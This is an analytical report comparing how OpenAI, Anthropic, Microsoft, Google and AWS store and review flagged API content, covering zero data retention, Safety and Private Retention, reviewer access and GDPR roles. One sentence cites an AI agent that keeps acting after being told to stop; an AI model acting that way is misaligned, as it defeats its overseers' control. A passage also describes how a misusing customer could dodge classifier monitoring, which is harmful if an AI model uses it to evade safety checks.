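Neither these rules nor OpenAI's API documentation sets a deadline for deleting an image that is awaiting review or that a reviewer has cleared. Customers therefore cannot tell how long OpenAI will keep an image that its classifier flagged by mistake.

ZDR also limits how much a report can contain. The U.S. Code lets a provider include the complete communication, but only if the provider has it. OpenAI mentions keeping the image but doesn't mention keeping the prompt that came with it. If the prompt is gone by the time a reviewer looks, investigators may receive the image without the text that would show why someone sent it.

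Text alone is a harder case. Since 2024 the duty to report has also covered apparent sex trafficking of minors and the enticement of children, which can take place entirely in writing. If a classifier flags such text from a ZDR customer, nobody at OpenAI can read it to confirm the suspicion, so only the customer can check. The classifier's score alone may not give OpenAI actual knowledge, and without actual knowledge it has no duty to report.

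### Safety Retention

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a specific customer if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing. When the customer uses that model, OpenAI may then keep whatever its classifiers flag, and people may read it. If OpenAI did this to the bank for GPT-6 Astra, it would still not store the bank's unflagged Astra requests or its requests to other models.

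The documentation does not define "severe risk activity". The phrase limits when OpenAI may start the arrangement, but once it has started, OpenAI may keep anything that potentially violates its usage policy or the customer's agreement. OpenAI could therefore start the arrangement because of concern about biological weapons, then store a flagged request about misleading advertisements and have its reviewers read it. A customer could reasonably ask OpenAI to limit storage to the risk named in the notice.

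The word "prevent" also allows OpenAI to retain content from customers it does not suspect of anything. For example, OpenAI could argue that a powerful new model makes it necessary to retain flagged content from every virology laboratory that uses it. The clause refers to "specific customers" but does not limit their number, so OpenAI could apply Safety Retention to a whole industry as well as to a single suspect.

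### Private Retention

Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, also applies to specific customers and models after written notice. OpenAI does not have to identify a severe risk or give any other reason before imposing it. The company keeps the customer's content in encrypted abuse monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems can examine these logs as part of Private Safety Processing (PSP), but people may read them only if the law requires it.

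It is unclear how much content goes into the logs. Under the general clause, "customer content will be retained", which, read literally, covers every prompt and response. For its Decisions API, OpenAI says it may keep "flagged content and a sample of requests". OpenAI also says this endpoint follows the same Private Retention policy as the Responses API, so that description may also apply to other endpoints.

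If a customer sent 20,000 requests a day, classifiers flagged 0.05% of them, and OpenAI stored those plus a 1% sample of the rest, it would keep about 210 requests a day instead of all 20,000. The 1% is an assumption, because the documentation gives no sampling rate. A sample can help with safety by revealing misuse that the classifiers missed, which flagged content alone cannot do.

Customers also need to know who holds the encryption keys. In its August 2026 preview of PSP, OpenAI described an option in which it stores the content but the customer controls the keys, and OpenAI's staff have no copy. The Private Retention documentation mentions encryption but does not identify who holds the keys. Private Retention's exception for legally required human review makes sense only if OpenAI can decrypt the logs in some circumstances or can get the customer to decrypt them.

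A customer on Private Retention would also lose the protection that ZDR customers had from the court order in the New York Times case, although encryption might limit what OpenAI could hand over.

The two arrangements therefore suit different customers. A law firm that mainly wants to stop outsiders from reading privileged documents would probably prefer Private Retention. A bank whose contracts restrict any storage by another company might prefer Safety Retention, which keeps only flagged content. But OpenAI reserves the right to impose either one and does not promise customers a choice.

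OpenAI can impose both arrangements on any customer it has approved for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Their health provisions allow a hospital with the necessary agreement to keep sending patient data after OpenAI has started storing some of it. IntuitionLabs' guide for life-science companies describes both arrangements as provisions on handling protected health information, but that is only part of their purpose.

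### Scope and duration

| Rule | When it applies | What OpenAI may keep | Notice | Retention period in the API documentation | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image exception | A classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material | The image | None promised | None (the law requires one year after a report) | Human reviewers, and the authorities after a report |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI finds it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk | Content that classifiers flag | Written, in advance | None | Human reviewers |
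| Private Retention | OpenAI decides to apply it; no stated condition | Customer content; for the Decisions API, flagged content and a sample | Written, in advance | None specific to the arrangement | Nobody, unless the law requires it |

Private Retention may follow the ordinary 30-day limit, since OpenAI puts the content in abuse monitoring logs. But OpenAI could easily keep flagged content longer by invoking the limit's exception for preventing harm. The company refers customers to Appendix A of its technical white paper on PSP for more about Private Retention. It gives no such reference for Safety Retention, and it does not say that content kept under it goes into the 30-day logs. A customer who receives a notice should ask for a deletion date in writing.

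OpenAI also gives no end date for the arrangements themselves. Once an investigation has cleared a customer on Safety Retention, the customer could argue that storage is no longer "reasonably necessary". The Private Retention clause has no condition that could lapse in this way.

OpenAI lists 13 endpoints as eligible for ZDR, some with limitations, but only three as eligible for Safety Retention and Private Retention: Chat Completions, Responses and Decisions. It does not explain what happens if a customer uses an affected model through another endpoint.

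Customers in Europe can use regional storage under either arrangement, but for Japan, Canada, Britain and several other places, OpenAI lists only ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring as meeting the requirement. A Japanese bank that lost ZDR for one model might therefore also lose local storage for that model, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

### How advance notice affects an investigation

OpenAI has to give notice before it starts Safety Retention, so it cannot keep the requests that first made it suspicious. Suppose classifiers flag five requests a day from one customer, beginning on 1 March, and OpenAI starts Safety Retention on 19 March. By then it may have 90 classifier results but none of the text. A provider with a standing exception could have kept all 90 exchanges. If the customer had made a single dangerous request and then stopped, OpenAI could never read it.

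OpenAI does not specify how far in advance it must give notice, so an hour might satisfy the wording. A month would give an honest customer time to inform its own clients and amend its contracts, but it would also give a dishonest customer time to finish any misuse.

The effect of the notice depends on who is misusing the model. A customer who is misusing it learns from the notice that OpenAI is watching and on which model. The customer could then switch to a model the notice does not cover, open another account or go to a different provider. The customer could also word requests more carefully, since OpenAI keeps only what its classifiers flag. Safety Retention might then record nothing. It could still prevent harm on that model, which is one of its two stated purposes, but the misuse might continue elsewhere.

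Often the culprit will be someone other than the customer, such as an employee, a user of the customer's product or a thief with a stolen API key. In these cases notice can help an investigation, because it goes to the company, which can search its own records without alerting the culprit. If those records are complete, they include requests that no classifier flagged, so they can show more than Safety Retention would. A company that immediately replaces a stolen key will stop the misuse but may lose the chance to find out who was responsible.

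Notifying the customer does little harm when the problem is the AI system rather than the customer. In its August statement, OpenAI gave the example of an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. An honest customer has good reason to help OpenAI rather than hide the problem, but OpenAI still would not have a record of the agent's earlier steps.

OpenAI's approach therefore relies heavily on the customer's cooperation and record-keeping. Gogia, quoted by CBINEWS, says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Gogia was discussing PSP, but the description also fits standard ZDR. The approach works if the customer is honest and keeps good logs, but a guilty customer can delete them. Even an innocent customer may have few logs, particularly if it chose ZDR to keep as few copies as possible.

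The main argument for OpenAI's approach is that it exposes fewer innocent customers. Under a standing exception, the provider may keep wrongly flagged content from any customer. In the earlier example of a two-stage classifier, only 46% of flags were correct when 1 in 100,000 requests broke the rules. If OpenAI used the same classifiers only on customers who broke the rules in 1 in 1,000 requests, about 99% of flags would be correct.

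That gain depends on choosing the right customers. If OpenAI chose them by number of flags alone, it would often pick laboratories and security firms whose legitimate work sets off classifiers. Suppose only 1 in 100,000 of a laboratory's requests breaks the rules, but the classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of its harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would then be correct, and under Safety Retention reviewers would mostly see the laboratory's confidential research.

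A provider could reduce the conflict between preserving evidence and notifying customers by encrypting flagged text and deleting it after a few days unless it told the customer it was opening an investigation. Investigators would have the first suspicious requests, and the customer would know that someone might read them. But this would be a standing exception to zero data retention, though a short one, and customers who cannot allow any outside storage would still object.

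## How cloud platforms and other developers treat flagged content

Many companies buy AI models through a cloud platform they already use, such as Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services (AWS), instead of directly from the developer. The platform's rules on flagged content may then replace the developer's, depending on which company is the data processor for the customer's prompts and outputs.

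### Why the seller matters

Customers can buy Claude by six routes, and Anthropic is the processor on four of them.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Data processor |
|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed service | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed service | Google |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS |

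Anthropic's two-year exception to zero data retention (ZDR) applies where Anthropic is the processor. For Google's managed service and Bedrock (AWS's platform for running models from many developers), Anthropic refers customers to the cloud company's terms.

The two Amazon routes are easy to confuse. Under AWS's service terms from May 2026, customers of Claude Platform on AWS authorise AWS to transfer their content to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS in a location of its choosing. Amazon's marketplace handles the billing. This product is therefore unsuitable for customers, such as a bank, that want their data to stay with Amazon.

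In Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure that sells AI models, Microsoft processes the data for OpenAI's models but names Anthropic as the processor for Claude and offers ZDR for sensitive work. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that customers can have Claude hosted on Azure, but automatic safeguards may still flag content for Anthropic's safety team, so some text can leave Azure. InfoQ also quotes a Reddit user whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry. One anonymous post is weak evidence of what banks in general think, but the objection makes sense if a bank has approved Microsoft as a processor and not Anthropic.

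### Microsoft

Microsoft's abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models stores only some exchanges. When its classifiers or checks for suspicious patterns detect possible abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's exchanges for review. An AI model normally reviews the sample, and Microsoft does not store the text for this review. It does store prompts and outputs for human review, which it may use when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

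A flag alone would therefore not make Microsoft keep the bank analyst's question about hiding assets. If the AI reviewer settled the matter, Microsoft should have no stored copy. What happens when misuse spans several requests is less clear. Human reviewers may read exchanges that form part of a suspicious pattern, but a pattern takes time to appear. Microsoft doesn't explain whether it holds some exchanges before it has recognised the pattern or its reviewers see only the later ones.

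Microsoft's current documentation also gives no retention period for the stored text. In September 2024, the company still wrote that it stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Simon (2025) pointed out that this sentence had disappeared and asked whether the limit still applied. Two days later, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee who moderates the forum, replied that the period was up to 30 days. That answer may well still be right, but it is nearly two years old, and a forum reply is less reliable than a contract term.

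Microsoft lets approved customers turn off both storage and human review through a setting called modified abuse monitoring. It accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. Once approved, a customer can confirm the change in Azure, where the "ContentLogging" entry has the value "false".

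Microsoft lists no exception that lets it keep flagged text after a customer opts out of human review. Automated systems may still check exchanges as they happen, though Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. If these checks find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention to similar effect, whereas Microsoft asks for the customer's agreement. A customer that refuses keeps its text out of storage but may lose the service.

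Microsoft does not give OpenAI access to prompts or outputs from OpenAI models on Azure, so a company can use these models there without OpenAI holding its flagged content.

### Google

Google's rules depend on the model, the contract and whether the customer uses Agent Platform or the Gemini API. Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, is part of Google Cloud, while the Gemini API is a separate service for developers.

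For most Gemini models on Agent Platform, Google may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs further investigation, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The rule mentions prompts but not responses, so an investigator could read the analyst's question about hiding assets, along with any earlier conversation sent with it, but might not see whether the model answered. Google doesn't encrypt these logs with customer-managed keys, so the customer can't make them unreadable by withdrawing a key.

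This rule applies only to customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt by default. If a small law firm signs up online and a large bank has a Master Agreement, Google may keep the law firm's flagged prompts for 90 days but not the bank's, even if the law firm's work is more confidential.

Until recently, the law firm could have asked Google Cloud for an exemption. In August 2026, Google Cloud linked to an opt-out form and promised not to store any prompts for approved accounts. By November, it had removed the form from its abuse monitoring documentation. Google may still grant exemptions privately, but customers on the online terms can no longer count on a published way to get one.

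Some Gemini models also store intermediate calculations from a customer's prompts on disk for up to 24 hours by default, even if nothing has been flagged, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Customers can switch this off for each project, which matters if they cannot allow any lasting copy.

#### Google's more capable and more permissive models

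As of November 2026, Google Cloud has a separate rule for what it calls Google Frontier Models. The only model on the list is a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, whether or not a classifier has flagged them. It keeps the logs inside the customer's cloud environment and processes them automatically, including by turning the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that software can compare to find similar passages.

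Google says these logs meet ZDR standards for Master Agreement customers, because the logs stay in the customer's environment and Google has no right to let people read them. This is a loose use of "zero data retention", since a copy of every exchange may exist for a month and Google's software can analyse it. Master Agreement customers still get more privacy than those on the online terms, whose flagged prompts Google's staff may read.

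Google keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use "Advanced AI" models from other developers. These models include every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. They also include recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. An administrator has to accept a safety addendum for each project before the project can use any of these models. Some developers offer ZDR for particular models, which exempts approved projects from the addendum, but a Master Agreement is not enough to get it because the developer also has to agree.

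Google and Anthropic describe the sharing of this data differently. Google Cloud requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic writes that retained data on Agent Platform stays within the cloud provider's environment. These statements could both be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs inside Google's systems. That would fit a change Google made in November, when it added "Model Providers" to the companies that run automated investigations. Google's statement may also be out of date, since it names only the June models and not their successors. Customers whose contracts forbid disclosure to Anthropic should get a written answer before enabling the models.

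#### The Gemini API

On the Gemini API, Google stores the same content whether or not it is flagged. In April 2026, Google gave a retention period of 55 days for all prompts, outputs and any context supplied with them. Flags do affect which content its staff may read. Google may also use the logged data to train models that enforce its policies, but it rules out this use for abuse logs on Agent Platform.

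For projects approved for ZDR, Google removes prompts, responses and identifying details such as IP addresses before it writes the log, according to its *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* (May). Google lists no exception for flagged text, so the text of a flagged request should never reach the log. As written, this is a stronger promise than Anthropic's Legacy ZDR.

Customers can still lose that protection by using certain features. If a developer lets Gemini look up facts with Google Search, Google keeps the prompts, context and outputs for 30 days, and the customer cannot prevent this. On Agent Platform, the same feature stores search queries and context for up to three days without linking them to the customer.

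### Amazon Bedrock

An older version of AWS's abuse detection rules for Bedrock ruled out both storage and human review of prompts and outputs. Service terms dated 1 June 2026 let AWS store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

Later that month, Claude Fable 5 launched on Bedrock with the further condition that customers let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which required 30 days of storage and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had no other setting to choose, although AWS had kept data from every earlier Bedrock model within its own systems. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026) records that AWS removed the contract wording about this transfer on 2 September. AWS now does the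 review itself and shares no content with model developers.

Bedrock customers control storage by choosing one of the retention modes described in AWS's *Data retention*. "None" forbids any lasting copy. "Default" accepts whatever storage the model normally requires, and "aws_review" also lets AWS staff read the content. Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock rejects requests from customers whose setting is stricter. This is safer for customers than Anthropic's API, which mostly does not block features that store data. But each Bedrock setting covers only one AWS region, so customers have to repeat it in every region they use.

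What AWS keeps then depends on the model:

- For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores neither prompts nor outputs, even if the customer has chosen a more permissive mode.
- For OpenAI's models, apart from four open-weight ones, AWS keeps only traffic that classifiers have flagged. It may hold this for up to 30 days for automated analysis, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR.
- For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and may have people review it.

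AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows human review of Fable traffic only when classifiers have flagged it, but AWS's retention guide allows review of "any request". Under the same abuse detection rules, eligible customers get zero data retention for Fable until 31 December 2026 as part of Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme.

AWS may also store and review an image that appears to show child sexual abuse, to determine whether it does. AWS mentions no retention mode that prevents this, so customers should assume it can happen even under the "none" mode.

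Some customers let AWS send requests to whichever region has spare capacity. If AWS stores such a request, it does so in the region that processed it, which may not be where the customer keeps its other data.

### One Claude model bought by two routes

Suppose the bank uses Claude Opus 4.8, which does not require 30-day retention, and a classifier flags the analyst's question about hiding assets. The bank could have bought access to the model in two ways.

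If a bank buys the model from Anthropic under Legacy ZDR and an exchange containing a loan agreement is flagged, Anthropic may keep the exchange, including the agreement, for up to two years. AWS would store none of it if the bank bought the model on Bedrock instead.

AWS could still act on the flag. It may email the bank to ask how it uses Bedrock, and may suspend the bank's access if nobody replies. But, like OpenAI under standard ZDR, AWS would have no text to check the bank's explanation against.

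The June service terms allow AWS to store any Bedrock content for up to 30 days, so AWS could start storing Opus 4.8 traffic by changing the model's requirements, without rewriting those terms. The bank can protect itself by setting its retention mode to "none". If AWS then raised the requirement, Bedrock would reject the bank's requests, and the bank would find out at once.

The difference between the routes also weakens Anthropic's exception as a safety measure. A customer planning to misuse Opus 4.8 could buy it on Bedrock to avoid having flagged content kept for two years. A legitimate laboratory whose work often triggers classifiers has the same incentive. Google's managed service is similar. Google Cloud turns off prompt logging for other developers' models by default, and the Advanced AI rules cover Opus 4.8 only when a customer uses it in the cyber programme.

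Changing the seller makes less difference with Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day requirement on every platform. The bank could still choose who holds the content. If it bought directly, Anthropic would hold the content and could keep flagged exchanges longer. On Bedrock, AWS would hold it and would not share it with Anthropic. AWS does not give a longer period for flagged exchanges, so an investigation that began on day 25 might have only five days before AWS deleted the text. Because Anthropic describes 30 days as a minimum and AWS describes it as a maximum, AWS has very little room to satisfy both.

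Retention varies even more between sellers of OpenAI's models. Suppose the bank sends 20,000 requests a day to one of OpenAI's newer models, classifiers flag 0.05% of them, and the bank has no opt-out. Google would hold about 600,000 exchanges at any time under its Advanced AI rule, and OpenAI could hold as many in its ordinary 30-day logs. AWS would hold only the flagged exchanges, about 300. Microsoft would hold only those it had selected for human review. Much of this difference would disappear if the bank got ZDR or modified abuse monitoring, so a buyer should compare the terms it can obtain as well as the defaults.

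### Models from smaller developers

Data retention can also depend on how a customer buys access to models from smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, which sell both directly and through cloud platforms. Google's default of not logging prompts covers partner and open models generally. AWS lists special storage rules only for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although its service terms allow it to add others.

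Microsoft acts as the data processor when customers use other developers' models through a serverless API, which means that Microsoft runs the machines. If Microsoft has designated the model an "Azure Direct Model", the same sampling and review rules apply as for OpenAI's models, and the developer receives no prompts or outputs. A customer may therefore be able to use a small developer's model without assessing that developer's storage practices. A customer that buys directly from the developer needs to ask about flags, retention periods and opt-outs.

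### The terms compared

The last column gives the date of the terms or, for Microsoft, the date of the latest change Microsoft lists. "Refuse" means the customer can keep using the model without the storage.

| Provider and service | What triggers storage | What the provider keeps | Longest stated period | Human review | Can the customer refuse? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | A flag | Inputs and outputs of the chat or session | 2 years | Possible, not guaranteed | No standard opt-out | December 2026 |
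| Anthropic, Covered Models bought directly | Every request | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, or longer for a safety investigation | Possible | Only with special permission or under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, standard ZDR | Possible child sexual abuse image | The image | Not stated | Yes | No | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | A flag, after written notice | Flagged content | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Late 2026 |
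| OpenAI, Private Retention | Use of the affected model, after written notice | Customer content, possibly only flagged content and a sample | Not stated for this arrangement | Only if the law requires it | Not stated | Late 2026 |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure | Selection for human review after signs of abuse | Sampled prompts and outputs | Not stated | Yes | Yes, if approved | October 2025 |
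| Google Agent Platform, most Gemini models | A flag that needs investigation | Prompts | 90 days | Yes | Master Agreement customers are exempt; no published opt-out for others | November 2026 |
| Google Agent Platform, Google Frontier Models | Any request | Prompts and responses | 30 days | Flagged prompts, for customers on online terms | Not stated | November 2026 |
| Google Agent Platform, Advanced AI models | Every request | Prompts and responses | 30 days | Flagged prompts | For some models, if the developer approves | November 2026 |
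| Google Gemini API | Every request | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | Flagged content | Yes, if approved for the project | April 2026 (storage), May 2026 (opt-out) |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Apparent child sexual abuse image | The flagged input or output | Not stated | Yes, for such images | No | November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | A flag | Flagged inputs and outputs | 30 days | No, except for apparent child abuse images | Yes, if eligible | November 2026 |
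| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable models | Every request | Inputs and outputs | 30 days | Yes, by AWS | Eligible customers only, until 31 December 2026 | November 2026 |

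## Who may read flagged content

A provider can store flagged content without anyone reading it. Before a person sees it, software usually checks it again and somebody has to approve access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each publish rules for parts of this process, but the rules differ on who may read the content and where that person works.

### From the stored copy to a decision

After a provider flags and stores the bank analyst's question about hiding assets, software normally reviews it next. Anthropic describes automated review as the default for content it retains from Covered Models. It has also advertised for an engineering manager whose work includes "Claude-driven review workflows", so its own models probably sort some cases before people see them. Microsoft also normally has an AI model review the text first.

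At Microsoft, team managers approve access when a reviewer needs it. Reviewers use specially secured computers and look up individual exchanges by request ID, which makes it harder to browse a customer's traffic.

The reviewer may see the question that caused the flag, along with the loan agreement and earlier exchanges sent with it. The reviewer might need the agreement and exchanges to tell that the analyst was trying to prevent fraud, but they are also what the bank least wants an outsider to read.

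Finally, Microsoft's reviewers follow set guidelines to confirm or correct the classifier's result. At all three companies, a customer can lose access to the service after a confirmed violation.

### Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic makes its most detailed promises about Covered Models. By default, none of its staff can read the content retained from these models. A small set of approved reviewers can access it through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter or switch off. Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data.

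Anthropic does not make the same promises for content flagged under Legacy ZDR. It limits them to customers that had zero data retention and turned on storage to use a Covered Model, and its developer documentation on Legacy ZDR doesn't mention who may read flagged content. The same controls may well apply in practice, since it would be odd to build a secure review system and leave out other business customers. But the written terms give a customer whose flagged text Anthropic may hold for two years less protection against people reading it than a customer who agreed to 30-day storage.

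The general security measures in Anthropic's data processing addendum still apply to legacy ZDR customers. Anyone Anthropic authorises to handle personal data must have a duty of confidentiality, and employees undergo background checks and annual training. Anthropic gives employees only the access their jobs require and logs what they do. The addendum does not limit review to a small group or protect the log from alteration by reviewers. Even a log that reviewers cannot alter helps only if someone else checks it, so customers should ask who does.

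Anthropic's own staff probably do most of the reading. A July 2026 copy of its subprocessor list, kept by ConductAtlas, includes no content-moderation firm among the outside companies that handle customer data. The list does include companies for user support and for "fraud and abuse detection", and the second description is broad enough that a cautious customer might ask what those companies receive. Anthropic stores data in the United States but may carry out safety reviews in any country where it or an affiliate operates.

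### OpenAI's outside reviewers

OpenAI may send samples of flagged content to outside companies. Its *Sub-processor list* (OpenAI, 2026) names TaskUs (Philippines) and Accenture (United States, Canada and the Philippines) as content moderators, and Cinder (United States) as the supplier of a moderation platform.

The arrangement covers customer content from the API and ChatGPT Business. For ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, TaskUs and Cinder moderate only GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that users build. If a GPT is private to a person or workspace, the customer has to start the moderation, for example by reporting the GPT. So an outside moderator could read the analyst's question if it came through the bank's ordinary API account, but the list does not provide for this if the analyst typed it into ChatGPT Enterprise.

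OpenAI excludes ZDR customers' API data from Cinder's entry but not from those of TaskUs and Accenture. This is probably because TaskUs and Accenture also provide customer support, and a ZDR customer can still choose to share data when asking for help. Under standard ZDR, OpenAI should have no flagged text to send either company. OpenAI promises that its personnel cannot review ZDR customers' content, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse.

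OpenAI does not say who may review flagged content under Safety Retention. Because the affected model no longer qualifies for ZDR, the exclusion for Cinder may no longer apply. A customer who receives a Safety Retention notice should ask whether samples will go to outside companies.

OpenAI lets authorised employees access some API data if they need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and it also allows access by "specialized third-party contractors", according to its enterprise privacy page as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026).

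OpenAI places some limits on outside reviewers. The moderation platform may keep samples only while a review lasts. OpenAI also requires suppliers to approve each request for access to systems holding its data, and to audit that access at least quarterly. Under its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), OpenAI remains liable for its subprocessors' conduct.

OpenAI gives customers 30 days to object when it adds a subprocessor. If they cannot agree on a solution, either side may end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees. Anthropic allows 15 days for objections. These rights apply only to additions, so a new customer who objects to an existing subprocessor has to negotiate or choose a service that doesn't use it.

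### Microsoft's reviewers

Microsoft uses only its own employees to review content from OpenAI's models on Azure. If a customer deploys a model in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers work there. Microsoft does not promise local reviewers for Britain or Japan, although it stores the content it keeps for review in the customer's chosen region.

If a reviewer in the Philippines opens a file on a German server, EU privacy regulators generally treat this as a transfer of data out of Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic use contract clauses approved by the European Commission to make such transfers lawful. A French bank may still prefer Microsoft, because the bank could then tell its clients that nobody outside Europe will read flagged text.

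| Flagged content | Who may read it | Where readers work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Not specified | Any country where Anthropic or an affiliate operates |
| Anthropic, Covered Models bought directly by customers with ZDR | A small set of approved reviewers | Any country where Anthropic or an affiliate operates |
| OpenAI, ordinary API | Authorised employees and outside moderators | Outside moderators: the US, Canada and the Philippines; employees: not stated |
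| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Not specified | Not stated |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure | Authorised Microsoft employees | In the European Economic Area for models deployed there; otherwise not stated |

### Why customers object to readers

Many customers more readily accept an encrypted copy of flagged content that nobody opens than one that a stranger reads. The reader may still remember the content after the provider deletes the copy.

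Providers have designed some of their services to limit human review. OpenAI's Private Retention and, for some customers, Google's Frontier Model logs keep content but largely rule out human readers. Azure OpenAI customers are subject to human review by default, but Microsoft opted out its own office assistant, then called Microsoft Copilot for Microsoft 365.

Storage still matters to customers whose contracts restrict it. Some large American banks raised both storage and access with Anthropic through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes their security chiefs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight of the group's members worked on who would hold the data and the keys, what data could be reviewed automatically, and when, if ever, a person could read it.

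Law firms worry mainly about legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. Under American law, a client can lose this protection by sharing the communication with an outsider, though courts often make an exception for people who help the lawyer, such as translators. A law firm could argue that its AI provider helps in the same way, but an opponent could reply that a safety reviewer reads the text to enforce the provider's rules, not to help the client. It is uncertain which argument would succeed, so a careful firm would not want to risk a client's privilege on it.

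Flagged content may also contain inside information, such as a bank's plans for an unannounced takeover, and a reviewer who reads it could buy shares before the news comes out. European market rules require companies and their advisers to keep lists of the people working for them who have access to such information. The bank cannot list a reviewer whose name it doesn't know, and it may never learn that anyone opened the file.

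Hospitals have duties of confidentiality to their patients, but American health privacy law does not necessarily prevent someone outside the hospital from reading patient records. OpenAI's health provisions, for example, cover Safety Retention even though people may review flagged text. Anthropic's annual staff training includes that law. A hospital may still object because its patients would not expect an AI company's employee to read their records, particularly after a false alarm.

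Microsoft acknowledges that some customers may not have the right to let it store and read their content, which is one reason it offers modified abuse monitoring.

### Whether the provider is a processor or a controller

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor must follow the controller's documented instructions (Article 28). When a bank asks a model to summarise a loan agreement, the bank is normally the controller and the AI provider its processor. The provider's role is less clear when it keeps the agreement to check whether the bank broke the provider's usage policy.

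The providers' contracts mostly support the view that they remain processors. OpenAI counts both the customer agreement and the customer's settings as documented instructions. If the agreement allows OpenAI to keep flagged text, OpenAI can argue that the customer has instructed it to do so. In an older addendum, OpenAI (2024) listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the things it did on the customer's behalf. The addendum in force since January 2026 omits those words and refers more generally to delivering the services.

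Anthropic takes a similar position on Covered Models. Customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review their content, even if they have a ZDR agreement. When customers use these models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic agrees to process any such data on their behalf. This makes some sense, because customers also benefit if a safety review uncovers a stolen password or an employee's misuse.

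However, a contract alone can't settle whether a provider is a processor or a controller. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises in its guidelines on the two roles that the facts matter more than the contract's labels. It says decisions about which data to use, how long to keep it and who may access it normally belong to the controller.

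The provider makes most of the decisions about flagged content. It writes the usage policy, sets the classifier's threshold and chooses the reviewers, and the customer usually cannot refuse. In an archived privacy policy, Anthropic cited its "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for handling the data of people who use its commercial services, and listed enforcing its terms among those interests. A company needs a legal basis of this kind when it acts as a controller. The policy is only modest evidence that Anthropic is a controller of flagged content, since it may have been written more with account details in mind than the text of prompts.

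OpenAI's contract with its own suppliers fits either view, because it describes OpenAI as a company that "is or is acting on behalf of the Controller".

A provider can also be a processor for one step and a controller for another. Scanning requests as they arrive fits the processor role fairly well, because it is part of running the service safely. The case for calling the provider a controller is stronger when it keeps text against the customer's wishes in order to decide whether to act against that customer.

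After the contract ends, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to delete or return personal data, as the customer chooses, unless EU or national law requires storage. OpenAI's addendum makes an exception only for legal requirements. Anthropic also allows itself to keep data it needs to combat harmful use, which is hard to reconcile with being only a processor.

Whether the provider is a processor affects who has to justify a stored copy. Article 5 requires companies to collect data for specific purposes, use no more than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. If the provider is a processor, the bank is responsible for meeting these rules and may have to explain why a borrower's details remained in storage after a false alarm. The bank would also have a good argument that it can order the provider to delete those details.

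If the provider is a controller, it must itself justify storing the data. It also normally has to tell people that it holds their data, and it must deal directly with their requests to see or erase it. That would be awkward for a provider that has never dealt with the borrower and may not want to reveal an investigation. The bank would need a legal basis for passing the data to another controller.

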